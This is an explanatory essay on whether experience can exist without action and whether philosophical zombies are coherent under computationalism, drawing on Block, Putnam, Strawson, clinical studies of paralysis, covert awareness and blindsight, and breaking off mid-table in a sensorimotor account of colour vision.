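# Experience without action, and whether philosophical zombies are coherent under computationalism

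## What do "sense", "action", "zombie" and "computationalism" mean here?

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just as a person does but has no experiences. On the strictest version, it also matches a person atom for atom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, few people, if any, think that such beings exist, but philosophers argue about whether the idea is coherent. Under computationalism, the view that minds are computations, a being that carries out the same computation as a person would seem to have everything that a mind needs. A related question is whether a being that does nothing at all could have experiences, or whether feeling and doing are two aspects of one relation that a system has to itself.

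When a cook grabs the handle of a hot pan, four things usually happen together. Her nervous system registers the heat or the damage to her skin, she feels a hurt, she lets go, and she tells whoever is in the kitchen that the pan is hot. People loosely use the word "pain" for all four, but they are different things. If the pan is full of boiling oil and a toddler is standing beside her, she may feel the hurt and still keep hold of the handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) includes similar cases among the objections to logical behaviourism, the view that statements about mental states mean the same as statements about dispositions to behave. People with enough motivation can suppress their pain behaviour while in excruciating pain, and a skilled actor can produce the behaviour without any pain.

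### Sense and access

"Sense" means what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as the felt hurt of pain. Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls this phenomenal consciousness. He admits that he cannot define it without circularity and that anyone can only point to examples: the states we have when we see, hear, smell, taste and have pains, to which he would add thoughts, desires and emotions. He also assumes, and acknowledges as controversial, that experiential properties are distinct from all functional properties, including any that could be defined in terms of a computer program. Someone can use the word "sense" without accepting this assumption, and the definition should leave it out because it would settle the argument about computationalism in advance.

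Block's other notion is access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if, because the subject has it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and of speech. Block does not treat the speech condition as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. The cook's state meets all three conditions if she can infer that she needs a cloth, reach for one, and warn somebody. Block includes the word "rational" to exclude blindsight, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field but guess well about what is there. They can use the information to guess but cannot reason from it.

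In *Concepts of Consciousness*, a later revision of the same paper, Block changed "poised" to "broadcast". Being poised is a disposition, whereas an experience is actually happening, and he wanted the two notions to be comparable. The change matters in cases like this one. Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block says you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. That works if access requires broadcasting. If access required only availability, an opponent could reply that you had access all along, because the noise was available.

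Block thinks that each kind of consciousness could, at least conceptually, occur without the other. His example of access without experience is a robot that is computationally identical to a person but has a silicon brain that does not support experience. His example of experience without access is an animal that still has experiences after brain damage has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control. He expects any actual cases to be more controversial than these.

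Access consciousness is defined partly by its link to action, so a creature with access-conscious states but no readiness to act on them is close to a contradiction in terms. The question of whether consciousness can exist without action is therefore only interesting when it is about sense.

### Four grades of action

"Action" stretches too, and the claim that there can be experience without action changes with it.

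In the narrowest sense, an action is an overt movement, such as letting go of the handle or speaking. The cook has experience without action in this sense while she grips the pan and keeps quiet. It is uncontroversial that this happens. Even the logical behaviourists wrote about dispositions to behave and did not require every pain to produce a wince.

The cook who holds on could have let go, though, so she still has the capacity to move. It is a stronger claim that experience is possible without that capacity, because it means somebody could lose all ability to move, even to move her eyes or speak, and still feel pain. This claim is also harder to check, because a person in that condition cannot tell anyone what she feels.

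Even while motionless, she might still have inner control, such as the ability to turn her attention towards the burn or away from it, or to decide to count to ten. Block points out that attending to the feel of the shirt on your neck moves it from the background to the foreground of your experience, and so changes what the experience is like. Attention is therefore something you do to your own experience. Someone who had experience without inner control would feel the hurt but be unable to attend to it, ignore it or think about it on purpose.

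In the widest use of the word, a state counts as action if it has any causal effect on what the system does next. The hurt might, for example, leave a memory or sour a mood. Experience without action, in this use, is experience that affects nothing that comes after it in the system. Epiphenomenalists believe something close to this about all experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on zombies traces one version of the view to T. H. Huxley. In that version, physical processes explain everything that human bodies do, and experience is a by-product with no physical effects. Epiphenomenalists accept that the nerve activity behind the hurt has effects, but deny that the hurt itself does.

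So anyone who uses the widest grade has to say whether they mean that the experience itself has the effects, or only the accompanying physical state. The thesis that experience always comes with action is substantial if the experience has them, but nearly trivial if only the physical state does, since a stone warmed by the sun also affects what happens next.

An argument about one grade of action often doesn't apply to the others. For example, showing that experience survives total paralysis would refute the claim that experience needs the capacity to move, but not the claim that it needs inner control.

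### Computation

A computation, in the sense that matters for zombies, consists of a set of states and rules for passing between them. Here is a toy example, a machine with two internal states (calm and wary), two inputs (a cool pan and a hot one) and two outputs (hold and let go):

```
(calm, cool) -> (calm, hold)
(calm, hot)  -> (wary, let go)
(wary, hot)  -> (wary, let go)
(wary, cool) -> (calm, let go)
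```

Each line gives the present state and the input on the left, and the next state and the output on the right. The machine holds a cool pan when calm and drops the same pan when wary, so its response depends on its state as well as its input. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are states of this kind in a far larger table, likely one with probabilistic rules.

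The table is abstract, and something physical has to carry it out. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this relation implementation and defines it in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). A physical system implements the table if there is a mapping f from its physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones such that, for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′), being in a state s with f(s) = S and receiving an input i with f(i) = I reliably causes the system to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′. "Reliably" means that the system *would* make each transition if it were in the relevant state and received the relevant input, even if that transition never happens to come up.

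One label for the whole state of a brain is very coarse, so Chalmers prefers automata whose state is a list [S¹, S², S³, …], with one entry for each part of the system and a rule for how each entry depends on the others and on the input. Two systems have the same computational organisation if they implement the same automaton of this kind, in enough detail to capture how their behaviour is produced. This requires much more than giving the same responses, because for every finite automaton with many parts there is another with a single undivided state and identical input-output behaviour. Similarly, as Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, bubble sort and merge sort are different procedures that turn any given list into the same sorted list.

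### Three zombies

With that in hand, one can sort zombies by what they duplicate.

| Zombie | What it shares with a conscious person | Where it may differ, apart from having no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Every physical property, under the same physical laws | Nowhere physical |
| Functional | The full computational organisation | Material, such as silicon chips in place of neurons |
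| Input-output | The response to every input | Material and inner process |

In philosophy, the standard zombie is a physical duplicate of a human being that lacks consciousness. Chalmers, in *zombies on the web*, reserves the term "functional zombie" for a system that is physically unlike a human being but has the same functional organisation. He also mentions a looser use, the "zombie within", for the unconscious processing that guides many of our movements. This processing is part of an ordinary person rather than a duplicate of one.

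Every physical zombie is also a functional zombie. A physical duplicate under the same physical laws makes the same transitions from the same causes, and would do so even in circumstances that never arise, so it implements whatever the original implements. Every functional zombie is also an input-output zombie, because two systems that start in corresponding states and follow the same rules produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

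Neither step holds in reverse. A silicon copy of the cook's organisation is not a physical copy of the cook. A gigantic lookup table that stored the response she would give to every possible history of inputs would match her responses, but it would have nothing like her inner organisation. Showing that input-output zombies are impossible therefore rules out all three kinds, but ruling out only physical zombies leaves open whether the silicon copy or the lookup table could be a zombie.

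Different arguments need different kinds of zombie. Many physicalists, who hold that the physical facts fix all the facts about minds, accept that a merely functional or behavioural duplicate might feel nothing. Chalmers's argument against physicalism, which goes from the conceivability of zombies to their possibility, therefore needs physical zombies. A computationalist also has to address functional zombies.

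### Three versions of computationalism

Campero and colleagues describe computational functionalism as the view that computational organisation determines consciousness, and they warn that people use the term in two ways. Some mean the functions a system computes, in the spirit of Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation, while others mean how the system computes them. On the first reading, the lookup table might qualify as conscious. The unqualified word "computationalism" is best kept for a claim of the second kind, that having the right computational organisation is sufficient for experience. People who accept this claim may disagree about why it is true.

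An analytic computationalist thinks that computationalism follows from what our words mean. On this view, the concept of pain is the concept of a state with a certain role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism gives a deliberately simple version, in which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire conflicts, wincing or moaning. The clause about stronger desires covers the cook with the boiling oil. The definition seems circular, since belief, desire and anxiety are mental too. The standard repair, due to David Lewis and Frank Ramsey, replaces all the mental words with variables at once. On the repaired definition, there are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z*, *w* and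 wincing or moaning. Pain is whatever fills the place of *x*.

Identity computationalism says that pain is a certain kind of computation, but it doesn't claim that this is what the word "pain" means. Early identity theorists said that "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" (a kind of nerve activity) differ in meaning but might still name the same state, and that science would have to find out whether they do. Identity computationalism replaces the nerve activity with a computation, and likewise holds that we couldn't discover the identity just by reflecting on the word "pain".

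A law computationalist holds that experience and computation are distinct and that a law of nature connects them. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) starts from the premise that experience depends lawfully on the physical. He argues that functional organisation fully determines experience, and calls this position a sort of nonreductive functionalism. Campero and colleagues also leave room for this view, observing that the right organisation might suffice for consciousness by psychophysical law even if dualism is true. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the law need not hold in every possible world.

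The weaker thesis that *cognition* is computation is sometimes also called computationalism. Block finds the idea that reasoning and thought have a computational basis increasingly promising, but he thinks it is an open question whether experience has one. He contrasts the computational approach with a biological one, on which it matters what a mind is made of. Someone with these views could grant that a machine remembers, plans and draws inferences exactly as a person does, and still wonder whether it feels anything. So accepting the successes of computational psychology does not by itself commit anyone to computationalism about experience.

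### Three ways of coming apart

Two things may be separable in thought, in metaphysical possibility, or in a given mechanism.

To be *ideally* conceivable, a description must contain no contradiction that unlimited reasoning alone could find. We can separate water from H₂O in thought, because reasoning alone could never have told a medieval brewer that water contains hydrogen. "There is water here and no hydrogen" therefore does not contradict itself. A schoolchild can entertain the idea that pi is a fraction of whole numbers, but the idea is not ideally conceivable, because a proof shows that it contains a contradiction.

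Metaphysical possibility concerns how things could have been, regardless of what anyone can think. Philosophers usually take it to be wider than what the laws of nature permit. For example, unsupported stones near the ground fall, but it seems they could have hung in the air if the universe had other laws, so being unsupported and falling are separable in this sense. On the account that Saul Kripke made standard, water and H₂O are not separable, because if water is H₂O, there could not have been one without the other.

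A car's headlamps and engine are separable in a mechanism if cutting a particular wire turns off the lamps but leaves the engine running. In a car with a different design, the same cut might stop both. Whether they are separable therefore depends on the particular car, and finding out requires checking its wiring diagram or cutting the wire.

If someone has actually separated two things, then separating them is possible, and whatever is possible contains no contradiction. The reverse inferences are much more contentious, and a large part of the dispute over zombies is about whether something that contains no contradiction is therefore possible.

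A zombie is a case of action without sense. It moves and talks as the cook does, and a physical or functional zombie also directs its attention as she does, insofar as attention can be described causally. (A lookup table may have no attention to direct.) The converse case is a being that hurts but can do nothing. If such a being is possible, action is not necessary for sense, while a possible zombie would mean that action is not sufficient for it. One could consistently hold that nothing feels without acting and that zombies are possible, or that the right inner activity guarantees experience although some experiences occur without that activity. Only someone who thinks sense and action are strictly the same thing has to reject both cases.

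## Can there be experience without action, or action without experience?

Philosophers imagined people who feel without acting long before anyone could look for them with a brain scanner. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, used such people to argue against logical behaviourism. By then, few behaviourists still claimed that statements about pain could be translated into statements about behaviour. Most claimed only that the meaning of "pain" entails some statement about behaviour, perhaps one hedged with "normally".

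### Super-Spartans and weather watchers

Putnam's counterexample is a community of "super-spartans" who never wince, scream, sweat or grit their teeth, however much they hurt. If asked, they admit in a pleasant voice that they are in agony and that hiding it takes a great effort of will. They suppress their reactions for ideological reasons, after years of training. Putnam then supposes that, after millions of years, their children are born fully acculturated, already speaking the language and disapproving of fuss. Otherwise a behaviourist might answer that the children still flinch, and that this is enough to connect "pain" with behaviour.

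Putnam then imagines an "X-world" where nobody even admits to pain, and everyone pretends not to know the word. An X-worlder may still think to himself that if this goes on for another minute he will scream and disgrace his family. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, then "he is in pain" implies nothing about behaviour by itself, because what pain makes someone do depends on what else he believes and wants.

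The super-Spartans lack only part of one of the four grades of action, the overt movements that would express pain. They could scream if they chose to, and they have more inner control than most of us.

The behaviourist can reply that someone can be disposed to behave in a certain way without ever doing so, as an essay from the Royal Institute of Philosophy points out. A super-Spartan presumably would scream if he stopped caring about honour, and Putnam himself describes a convert who begins to wince and says that his pains are no worse than before. But "if he stopped caring about honour" is a condition on the super-Spartan's mind, and the behaviourist had promised to explain minds in terms of behaviour. The functionalism that Putnam sketches in a footnote as an alternative keeps the dispositions without making that promise, and it allows the same functional organisation to produce almost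 any overt behaviour, depending on the circumstances. The X-worlder's state comes from injury and makes him want to scream, though a stronger desire prevents him. A functionalist can therefore call that state pain, so the super-Spartans refute behaviourism but not functionalism.

Putnam also expected the objection that nobody could test whether X-worlders feel anything. He replies that watching them would not test it, but that there are other ways. Suppose that human brains emitted "V-waves", and that a simple scheme decoded these into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same scheme turned an X-worlder's V-waves into coherent English about how much the hot poker hurts, the best explanation would be that it hurts, since chance does not produce coherent English. Astronomers similarly infer cadmium in the sun from spectral lines, without first having to heat cadmium there. The inference could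 also fail. Putnam imagines further waves that decode as X-worlders gloating about how well they have fooled the "Earthians" into thinking they feel pain.

Galen Strawson took away more in *Mental Reality*. A passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) describes his weather watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they lack the physiology for any sort of behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. They have neither overt movement nor the capacity for it, but they seem to keep inner control, since nothing in the story stops one of them from deciding to concentrate on a cloud. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson uses "action" to mean overt public behaviour, which excludes the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic.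 Hope for rain can also cause a watcher disappointment, so the watchers keep the widest grade of action as well.

Strawson's main target was a theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it, or to do whatever one believes will get it. Strawson thinks that a creature with no such dispositions could still want sunshine, because it would be pleased by sunshine and displeased by cloud. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against conceptual functionalists' view of wanting. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, whose reply Atheist Ethicist summarises, deny that the watchers have desires, because there is nothing they could do to bring about what they supposedly want. Even if Döring and Eker are right, the watchers can still feel cold when the wind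 gets up, which is the part of the story that matters for sense.

Milligan thinks it is too easy for a functionalist to say that the watchers have dispositions to act, which they would show if they had legs. He accepts that a paralysed person keeps her dispositions, and thinks she is frustrated partly because they lead to nothing. But there have to be limits on the conditions that one may build into a disposition. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals that make up his body is not, even though it *would* applaud if somebody first arranged it into him. He takes from Strawson the rule that the triggering conditions cannot include turning the thing into an agent, and adding legs and a motor system to a rooted creature looks uncomfortably close to that.

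A better functionalist reply is that most of the role of pain is inside the head. Pain causes worry, distraction and a wish for it to stop, and a watcher's pain can do all of that. If the definition of pain also lists wincing among its effects, the watcher fails only that clause. David Lewis argued in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) that a man whose pain has bizarre effects is still in pain, because he is in the state that plays the usual role in his species. This doesn't help with the watchers, since none of them has ever winced. The functionalist has to say either that the inner part of the role is enough or that the watchers feel no pain. The first option seems much more plausible, but it means giving up the idea that experience needs a capacity to move.

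### Patients who cannot move

A person can have experiences while unable to move, as an experiment in 1947 showed. The anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him with curare, a drug that blocks the signals from nerve to muscle, to find out whether it also dulls the mind. They kept him breathing artificially. He reported afterwards that he had stayed awake, and he could recount what people had said and done to him while he was paralysed. The experiment had only one subject, but it is hard to see what a larger sample would add.

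People with locked-in syndrome live for years in a state close to experience without action. Damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, cuts the pathways that carry commands to the body and leaves most patients able to move only their eyelids and to look up and down. Bruno and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire about well-being to 168 members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Of the 91 who replied, 65 gave usable answers about their quality of life, with 47 describing themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. The replies leave little doubt that locked-in people have experiences, but they are weak evidence of how happy locked-in people are in general, because the sample favours those who were well enough and willing to answer.

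Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) worked with a man who had lost even reliable eye movement to motor neurone disease. Surgeons placed two small arrays of electrodes in his motor cortex, and he learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing how fast the nerve cells there fired. He used high and low tones to mean yes and no, and spelled out messages at about one letter a minute. The study had only one patient, and *PLOS Biology* had earlier retracted a paper by some of the same researchers about communication with such patients. But this time the man produced whole sentences, including requests about his care, so Putnam's point about coherent English applies.

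Patients who do not respond to anyone after a severe brain injury are a harder case, because they may have lost their experience along with their movement. Owen and colleagues (2006) asked a 23-year-old woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. The two tasks normally produce activity in different parts of the brain, and functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, showed the same patterns in her as in healthy volunteers. Monti and colleagues (2010) then tested 54 patients with disorders of consciousness and found five who could produce such activity on request. One of the five answered simple questions about his life by imagining tennis for "yes" and the house for "no".

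*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) is the largest such study so far, with 353 adults at six centres. Researchers asked the patients to alternate between resting and doing a mental task, such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. They used functional MRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or both to look for brain activity that switched on and off with the instructions.

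| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands on MRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The second row matters as much as the first, which people usually quote, because 69 patients who could obey a command in front of a doctor showed no sign of doing so on the scan or the EEG. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient has no experience. The 25% figure can't be applied to all unresponsive patients, because these patients were at specialist centres, the centres used somewhat different methods, and some of the 241 already showed other signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes.

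Some of these patients may also move more than anyone notices. Cheng and colleagues (2025) filmed the faces of 37 comatose patients and used software to track tiny skin movements after a spoken command. The software detected responses about four days earlier, on average, than clinicians did. Whether a response counts as "covert" or "overt" therefore depends partly on how closely someone looks for movement.

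Does following a command in a scanner show experience, or only that the brain is processing instructions? The patient has to understand a sentence, remember it, start a task, keep it up for perhaps half a minute and stop when told. The main reason to believe that these patients are aware is that nobody has seen healthy people do all of that without awareness. The scan directly detects something closer to access consciousness, and felt experience has to be inferred from it. Everyone makes the same inference about other people, and a philosopher who doubts it here should also doubt it for locked-in patients who answer questionnaires.

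### Anaesthesia and dreams

During many operations the anaesthetist gives one drug to make the patient unconscious and another to paralyse the muscles. If the first drug fails, the patient cannot move to show it. The isolated forearm technique tests for this. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm so that the drug cannot reach the hand, and then asks the patient to squeeze. Sanders and colleagues (2017) did this with 260 patients after the breathing tube had gone in, and 12 of them (4.6%) squeezed on request. None of the patients questioned after surgery remembered anything. Lennertz and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 338 younger adults, aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded.

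The cuff affects the hand and not the brain, so whatever the patients experienced, they would presumably have experienced without it, while unable to move at all. This makes the results unusually good evidence about whether experience requires movement. The results also suggest that forgetting is a poor guide to whether someone was conscious, because the responders, if they were conscious, later remembered nothing of it. A heavily drugged brain might obey a simple instruction without feeling anything, and this is difficult to rule out for a single squeeze. That explanation is less plausible for patients who use the hand to signal that they are in pain.

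Dreaming seems to give everyone experience with very little action each night. Most vivid dreams occur during rapid-eye-movement sleep, when the brainstem keeps nearly all muscles slack except those used for eye movement and breathing. The evidence for dreams is mostly what people report when they wake up. In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), Daniel Dennett suggested that a brain might compose a dream without any experience and load it into memory in time for waking. Konkoly and colleagues (2021) tested people who could realise during a dream that they were dreaming. They asked 36 sleeping participants questions, including simple sums, and the participants tried to reply with prearranged eye or face movements. In 158 attempts, the dreamers answered correctly 29 times and wrongly 5 times, and the rest produced no clear answer or no answer at all. Correct answers to sums during a dream are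 hard to reconcile with the idea that the dream only comes into being on waking, at least for these unusual dreamers.

Ordinary dreams are more interesting for the third grade of action, because most dreamers have little inner control. They go along with changes of scene, and usually cannot decide to examine the wallpaper or think something over. Still, they turn their heads, run and argue in their dreams, so we can't say that they do nothing like directing attention.

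Akinetic mutism, a rarer condition, comes closer. It can follow damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The patient is awake, not paralysed, and follows people with her eyes, but she hardly moves or speaks. Antonio Damasio described a woman who developed it after a stroke and later recovered. She said she had been able to follow the conversations around her but had not replied because she had nothing to say. She also said that her mind had been "empty" and that nothing had mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson thought that some people with neurological injuries might really lack dispositions to act while keeping dispositions to feel. This woman fits that description only in part, because much of her feeling seems to have faded along with her wish to act. But if her memory is right, she was still aware of the conversations around her, so experience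 can survive the loss of most inner control, though in a diminished form.

So experience requires neither overt movement nor the present capacity for it. (Sensorimotor theorists, who tie perception to the mastery of movement, answer the cases of paralysis and dreams by appealing to what the brain retains.) The evidence on whether experience requires inner control is much weaker, partly because the MRI tasks detect patients by their inner control, a limitation that better scanners won't remove. A patient who felt pain but could not direct her attention, hold an instruction in mind or imagine a tennis racket would fail all of them. The widest grade of action includes any effect at all. Every reported experience, or at least the brain activity behind it, left some trace that shaped the report, and researchers could not detect an experience that had no effects.

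### Cortex with nothing coming in or going out

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed in movement. They consider three candidates: brains kept alive outside the skull, brain tissue grown from stem cells, and the half of the cortex that surgeons disconnect in a hemispherotomy.

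Surgeons perform hemispherotomies mainly on children whose epilepsy starts in one damaged hemisphere and does not respond to drugs. They cut the fibres that connect much of that hemisphere to the other one, to the deeper parts of the brain and to the body, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The child wakes up and talks, using the other hemisphere. Nobody can question the disconnected hemisphere, because it cannot hear an instruction to imagine tennis or squeeze a hand in reply.

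Colombo and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at its electrical activity. They recorded EEG from ten awake children before the operation and again between six months and three years after it. The disconnected cortex showed large slow waves, below about two cycles a second, and a balance of slow to fast activity like that of deep sleep, general anaesthesia or the vegetative state. Activity in the connected hemisphere looked like that of wakefulness. The slow-wave pattern was still there years after surgery, so a temporary reaction to the operation does not explain it.

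The slow waves in the disconnected hemisphere count against an island of awareness in these children, but not decisively. People woken from deep sleep often report that they were dreaming, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have very large slow waves while they are plainly awake and playing. The disconnected hemisphere had also been diseased for years before the surgery, so it is a poor guide to how healthy cortex would behave. Nor do the slow waves show that the lack of action put this tissue to sleep. The surgeons also cut the incoming fibres, including those from the deep structures that normally keep the cortex awake, and the loss of that arousal may well be the whole explanation. Testing whether experience requires output would mean removing the outputs while leaving the arousal in place. Locked-in syndrome does roughly this, and locked-in patients are conscious.

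### Acting without seeing

Action without experience is easy to find if any machine counts. Strawson describes one with no electronics, only a round hole and a square hole, which sorts discs from squares when somebody slides them across the top. He then describes more sophisticated machines, and finally a living creature that is "naturally blindsighted", which has a nervous system much like ours and sorts shapes by the light they reflect but has no visual experience. It would be surprising, though, if a human being did, without experience, what the rest of us seem to use experience to do.

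Blindsight patients come closest to action without experience. In the best-known demonstration (de Gelder et al., 2008), the patient, T.N., had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides to two strokes and was blind on every ordinary test. The researchers asked him to walk down a corridor without his stick and did not tell him that they had put boxes and other objects in his way. He walked around all of them and said afterwards that he hadn't been aware of doing anything special.

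Many authors have taken cases like this to show what visual experience is for. Patients without it cannot use what their eyes take in for reasoning or planned action, so presumably experience makes such use possible. Block calls this a fallacy. The patient lacks both access consciousness and experience of the stimulus, so we cannot tell from the case which loss explains the failure to use the information. He repeats the psychologist Anthony Marcel's example of a thirsty patient who does not reach for a glass of water in his blind field, but adds that the example takes some poetic licence, since such patients probably couldn't make out a glass anyway.

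Block imagines a "super-blindsighter", a patient who has trained himself to guess without being prompted. The thought that there is an X on his left simply comes to him. He trusts it, and he can reason from it and reach for the X, but he insists that he sees nothing there. He knows about the X the way you might just know what time it is. If this is possible, there can be access to visual information without visual experience. Block did not claim that anyone like this existed, and nobody has convincingly described such a person since.

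The psychologist Martha Farah sees the absence of super-blindsighters as evidence against treating experience as a separate component. According to Block, she argues that if it were separate, damage could sometimes bypass it and leave performance intact, whereas blindsight is always worse than normal sight. Block answers with the example of a computer that runs on water pressure. It stops working properly without water, even if somebody could build an electrical computer with the same design that needs none. Experience might likewise play a causal role in us, even if a system with the same design could work without it. At least one result also contradicts Farah's premise that blindsight is always worse. Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007) found that the patient D.B. detected certain very faint patterns better in his blind field than in his sighted one, although the task was narrow and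 he was far from a super-blindsighter.

A more damaging objection is that these patients may see dimly after all, as Ian Phillips (2021) argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. Someone with a faint, odd impression unlike ordinary sight may well say he saw nothing, yet still do well when forced to choose between two answers. Psychologists call this reluctance to say "yes" a conservative criterion. Some patients report a "feeling" that something moved, which supports Phillips's case. However, Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) measured the patient G.Y.'s sensitivity in a way meant to be independent of his criterion. He was more sensitive when choosing between two intervals than when saying whether a stimulus had appeared, and people with normal sight looking at very faint stimuli did not show this difference. Caution about saying "yes" therefore does not seem to explain G.Y.'s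 results. It may explain much of what other patients say, and researchers often asked only a crude yes-or-no question about awareness. Blindsight is suggestive evidence for visually guided action without visual experience, but it would be rash to rest a philosophical argument on it.

Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 left the patient D.F. unable to recognise objects by their shape, although she could still see colours and textures. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) showed her a slot that they could turn to any angle. When they asked her to hold up a card at the same angle as the slot, her answers were close to random. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle as her hand approached, almost as well as healthy people did.

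Goodale and Milner (1992) explained this with two visual streams. The ventral stream, running from the visual cortex down towards the temple, produces our conscious perception of objects. The dorsal stream, running up towards the top of the brain, guides the hand from moment to moment. D.F.'s damage was mainly in the ventral stream. People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the dorsal stream, have roughly the reverse problem. They can say where a cup is but still reach to the wrong place.

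The division is less clean than it sounds. Schenk (2012) found that D.F. could scale her grip to an object's size only when her fingers met a real object at the end of the movement, so touch may have helped guide her grip, though Goodale and his colleagues dispute that interpretation. D.F. also had some damage outside the ventral stream. During the posting task, she was aware of a great deal, including the card, her arm and that she was trying to post something, so at most she lacked the experience of the slot's angle.

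Some philosophers and scientists have generalised from such cases to "zombie action", the idea that unconscious systems mostly control our actions and conscious vision plays little part. Shepherd, in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, argues that the strong versions of this idea are false and that conscious visual experience sometimes plays an important part in controlling action. His view still allows many fine adjustments of the fingers to happen without awareness. Current models of motor control have several levels, and a person might consciously direct the reach while a lower level controls the grip.

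Shepherd also describes an experience that the vision studies tend to leave out. When you lift a heavy weight, you feel the strain in your elbow and the pull on your wrist, but you also experience *trying* to lift it. You can have the same sort of experience when you try to keep your attention on a tiny detail, so it can accompany inner control as well as movement. It doesn't accompany everything we do. On a long walk, he says, his legs seem to move more or less on their own. But he argues that when the experience does occur, the brain activity underlying it is not distinct from the activity underlying the trying itself. If so, no surgeon could remove the experience without changing the effort. This claim covers only one kind of experience in human brains, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that experience is always a report produced after the action.

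### From blindsight to zombies

T.N. avoids obstacles without seeing them, and D.F. posts a card without seeing its angle. A person having a certain kind of epileptic seizure may go on walking, driving or playing the piano, reportedly with no consciousness at all, although Block notes that such behaviour is routine and inflexible. Enough cases like these might seem to add up to a whole person who does everything people do without feeling anything.

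However, all these people show their loss in what they say or do. T.N. says that he is blind, D.F. fails to match the angle, and the epileptic pianist plays mechanically. Researchers found the dissociations through such differences and explained them by damage visible on a scan. A zombie, even one of the input-output kind, would show no such difference. It would say that it could see the slot, and a physical zombie would also have an intact ventral stream. Blindsight is therefore not a partial case of being a zombie. Even the super-blindsighter, who can do almost everything with the visual information he takes in, differs from a sighted person when asked whether he sees the X.

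These cases weaken one quick argument against zombies, namely that complicated, visually guided behaviour obviously requires visual experience. Some of it may not. But even if one brain process can run without experience, that is no evidence that all of them could run just as they do now without it. Anyone who thinks a complete zombie is possible has to argue from what we can coherently conceive, because no patient could be an example of one.

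## Is the ability to act part of what experience is?

Someone paralysed by curare cannot turn her head, but she presumably still knows, in a practical way, how her view of the room would change if she did. Experience might therefore consist partly in knowing how to act, even though it can continue without movement. The experimental psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë built a theory of seeing on this kind of knowledge in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). They reject the common assumption that we see because the brain builds a picture of the world and activates it, since such a picture would not explain why anyone has an experience of it.

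### Seeing as something one does

O'Regan and Noë think nothing about a nerve signal in itself marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. They compare the brain to engineers steering a submarine by remote control after its cables have been mixed up. The engineers don't know which dial belongs to which sensor, but they can work it out by pressing buttons and watching how the dials change.

A *sensorimotor contingency* is a rule for how sensory input changes when the body moves. When you turn your eyes, the image slides across the retina. It spreads outwards when you walk forwards, and it vanishes when you blink. Blinking has no effect on what you hear, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. On this theory, rules like these make seeing visual and hearing auditory.

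Other contingencies come from the objects. If your eye moves along a straight line long enough that its ends don't matter, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, but the pattern changes when your eye moves off the line. This would be true even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, so a brain could detect that the line is straight without containing anything straight.

Colour works in the same way. A yellowish pigment covers the centre of the retina and absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength (bluish) light, so the input from a card changes when you look straight at it. The input also changes when someone brings up a yellowish lamp that outshines the bluish light from the window. In an example with invented numbers, a red card reflects 10% of short-wavelength and 60% of long-wavelength light, and a white card reflects 80% of both. The window supplies 100 units of short-wavelength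 light and 60 of long, and the lamp supplies 60 and 100. The pigment absorbs exactly half of the short-wavelength light.

| | Red card (short, long) | White card (short, long) |
|---|---|---|
| Window light, looking to one side | 10, 36 | 80, 48 |
| Window light, looking straight at the card | 5, 36 | 40, 48 |
| Lamplight, looking to one side | 6, 60 | 48, 80 |

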